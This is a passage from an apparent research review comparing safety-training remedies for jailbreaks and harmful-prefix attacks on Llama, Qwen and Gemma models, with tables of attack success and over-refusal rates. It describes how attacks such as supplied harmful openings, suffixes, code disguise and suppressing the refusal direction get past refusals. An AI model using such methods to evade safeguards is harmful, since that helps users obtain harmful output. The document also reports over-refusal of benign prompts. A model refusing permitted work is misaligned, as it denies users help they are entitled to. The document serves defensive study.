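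The table shows the share of harmful replies from three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat when the harmful text came at the start or partway through a refusal.

| Further training on | At the start, 50 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway, 50 tokens | Partway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
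| Worst insertions | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The new training also reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%, and that of automatically rewritten requests from 7.5% to 1.0%. The main results do not include over-refusal, an important gap given what Coalson and Hong found with recovery examples.

A refusal that turns harmful partway through is consistent with shallow alignment. If tuning leaves later predictions close to the base model's, the model should follow a harmful passage at token 100 as readily as at token 1. The recovery-trained model is a better test because its safety does reach later tokens, yet it still failed in 34.3% of cases when 100 harmful tokens appeared partway through. Measuring depth on replies that are harmful from the start therefore doesn't fully capture safety later in a reply.

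Gaps in the training examples can still explain the result. Recovery examples never show a refusal that turns harmful, and each method did best, or close to best, on the situation it had trained for. But the recovery-trained model also handled most of the insertions, which it had never seen, so the training taught it something more general than how to respond to a bad opening. Autoregressive consistency explains why the model needs such training, and the examples determine where it learns to resist.

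### Other remedies and what they assume

Recovery examples and adversarial insertions both train the model to refuse in new situations. Other methods are based on a different view of what the original training lacked.

Bach and colleagues assume that safety tuning was left unfinished because its gradients weaken along the reply. They find the 100 tokens that the base model most prefers relative to the tuned one in harmful contexts, then penalise the squares of those tokens' raw scores. The model also learns to imitate a "teacher" whose scores are

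$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{tuned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

which exaggerates every difference between the tuned and base models by a fifth. The training greatly reduced harmful replies after supplied openings in three models: from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B still failed 44.3% of the time, down from 85.9%. Scores on tests of general ability moved by about a point or less, but the main results do not cover over-refusal.

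HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, assumes that jailbreaks exploit the separation between the harm and refusal signals. Its loss uses c_harm and c_ref, the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\,m-c_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-c_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max(0,\,c_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,c_{\text{ref}})$$

Training strengthens each signal on harmful prompts until it reaches a target m, and pushes both signals to zero or below on benign prompts. The same loss applies to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so the model may still refuse when it misses harm in the prompt. Other loss terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's benign replies close to the original. The two signals become linked only because the model learns to raise them on the same prompts, since no term makes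 one trigger the other.

In Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced average attack success from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of benign XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%, and average scores on tests of ability and conversation stayed level. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same prompts did worse on both measures, with 15.7% attack success and 23.9% over-refusal. However, that tuning also lacked the penalty that keeps benign replies unchanged, so the comparison does not show how much of HARC's advantage comes from linking the signals. About 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC's protection.

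Coalson and Hong assume that refusal fails because it depends too much on a single signal. They compare this with a safety system that "fails open", like an electronic lock that releases when the power goes out. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations on harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction, removes both, and continues for ten rounds. A penalty keeps benign replies close to the original model's.

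Across the five models, this reduced average attack success from 28.4% to 1.6%. Another method, which trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations, reduced it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a model trained by removing only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it to 97%. However, the later directions were hardly active on ordinary harmful prompts, so the trained model probably does not have ten working copies of its refusal mechanism. Average refusals on the XSTest prompts rose from 7.6% to 20.4%, even though the training data included 200 other prompts from the same test.

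*ShallowDefend* starts from the opposite assumption to recovery training. If a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, developers can use that stretch to have the model explicitly assess the request and decide how to respond. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The version with a rule-based reward increased safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to use the same format without this training achieved only 66.3% and 71.8%, so training accounted for most of the gain in Llama and slightly less than half in Qwen.

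This method also made the models refuse more benign prompts. On XSTest, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. On a second set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. Conversation scores fell slightly in Llama and rose in Qwen. When the researchers kept the assessment but dropped the decision, Llama became less safe against human-written attacks than the original model. Dropping the assessment did much less harm. Writing about the user's intent is evidently not enough if the model never commits to a decision, which fits the mixed results of reasoning models.

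### When a remedy works for another reason

The table collects results for Llama 3 models of about eight billion parameters. The studies used different attacks and judges, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Attacks | Harmful replies before | After | Benign XSTest prompts refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Six prompt attacks | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2% | 74% |
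| Several refusal directions | Six prompt attacks | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Linked harm and refusal signals | Four prompt attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Explicit decision | Conversations over several turns | 40.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

A model can resist more jailbreaks by refusing more of everything. If we count every non-harmful reply as a refusal, recovery examples raised the log-odds of refusal by 1.7 on jailbreak prompts and by 4.9 on benign ones. Most of the change was therefore extra caution, which almost any training on refusals might produce. HARC raised the log-odds by 2.0 on jailbreak prompts and lowered them by 1.2 on benign ones. Extra caution cannot explain that, so the model must have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

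The success of Bach and colleagues' method is very little evidence for gradient decay, because methods based on rival explanations can achieve similar results. On Llama-2-7B, they measured 0.5% harmful replies after supplied openings with their own method and 0.8% with recovery examples. Two parts of their method could also improve safety whether weak gradients, missing examples or predictable text had left the tuned model close to the base model. The penalties fall mostly on punctuation, formatting and common words, which have little to do with harm, and the exaggerated teacher moves the model away from the base model at every token.

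HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that is already present, and requests disguised as code produce very little. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate of these requests only from 35.0% to 29.0%, but reduced that of persuasive rewording from 65.5% to 1.0%. This is what we would expect if some jailbreaks hide the harm and others leave a signal that training can use. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, success with code fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, perhaps because a larger model registers more of the harm. HARC gives less support to the idea that safety training must extend into the reply, because versions that trained only the prompt signals or only the reply signals reduced average attack success about as much as the full method.

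The strongest evidence against a single cause comes from the Llama-3-8B model that Coalson and Hong trained. It gave harmful replies to only 0.5% of jailbreak prompts, but when they supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of the reply, it gave harmful replies to between 83.5% and 87.5% of harmful requests. A model can therefore resist most prompt attacks and still fail once a harmful answer has begun. Shallow alignment explains that failure well, but a prompt attack also has to stop the model from refusing in the first place.

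In Gemma-2-9B, training on recovery examples did not prevent this. One attack that disguises the wording of the request still succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as before the training, and it reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity during the reply, the attack's success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same size instead left the rate at 80%.
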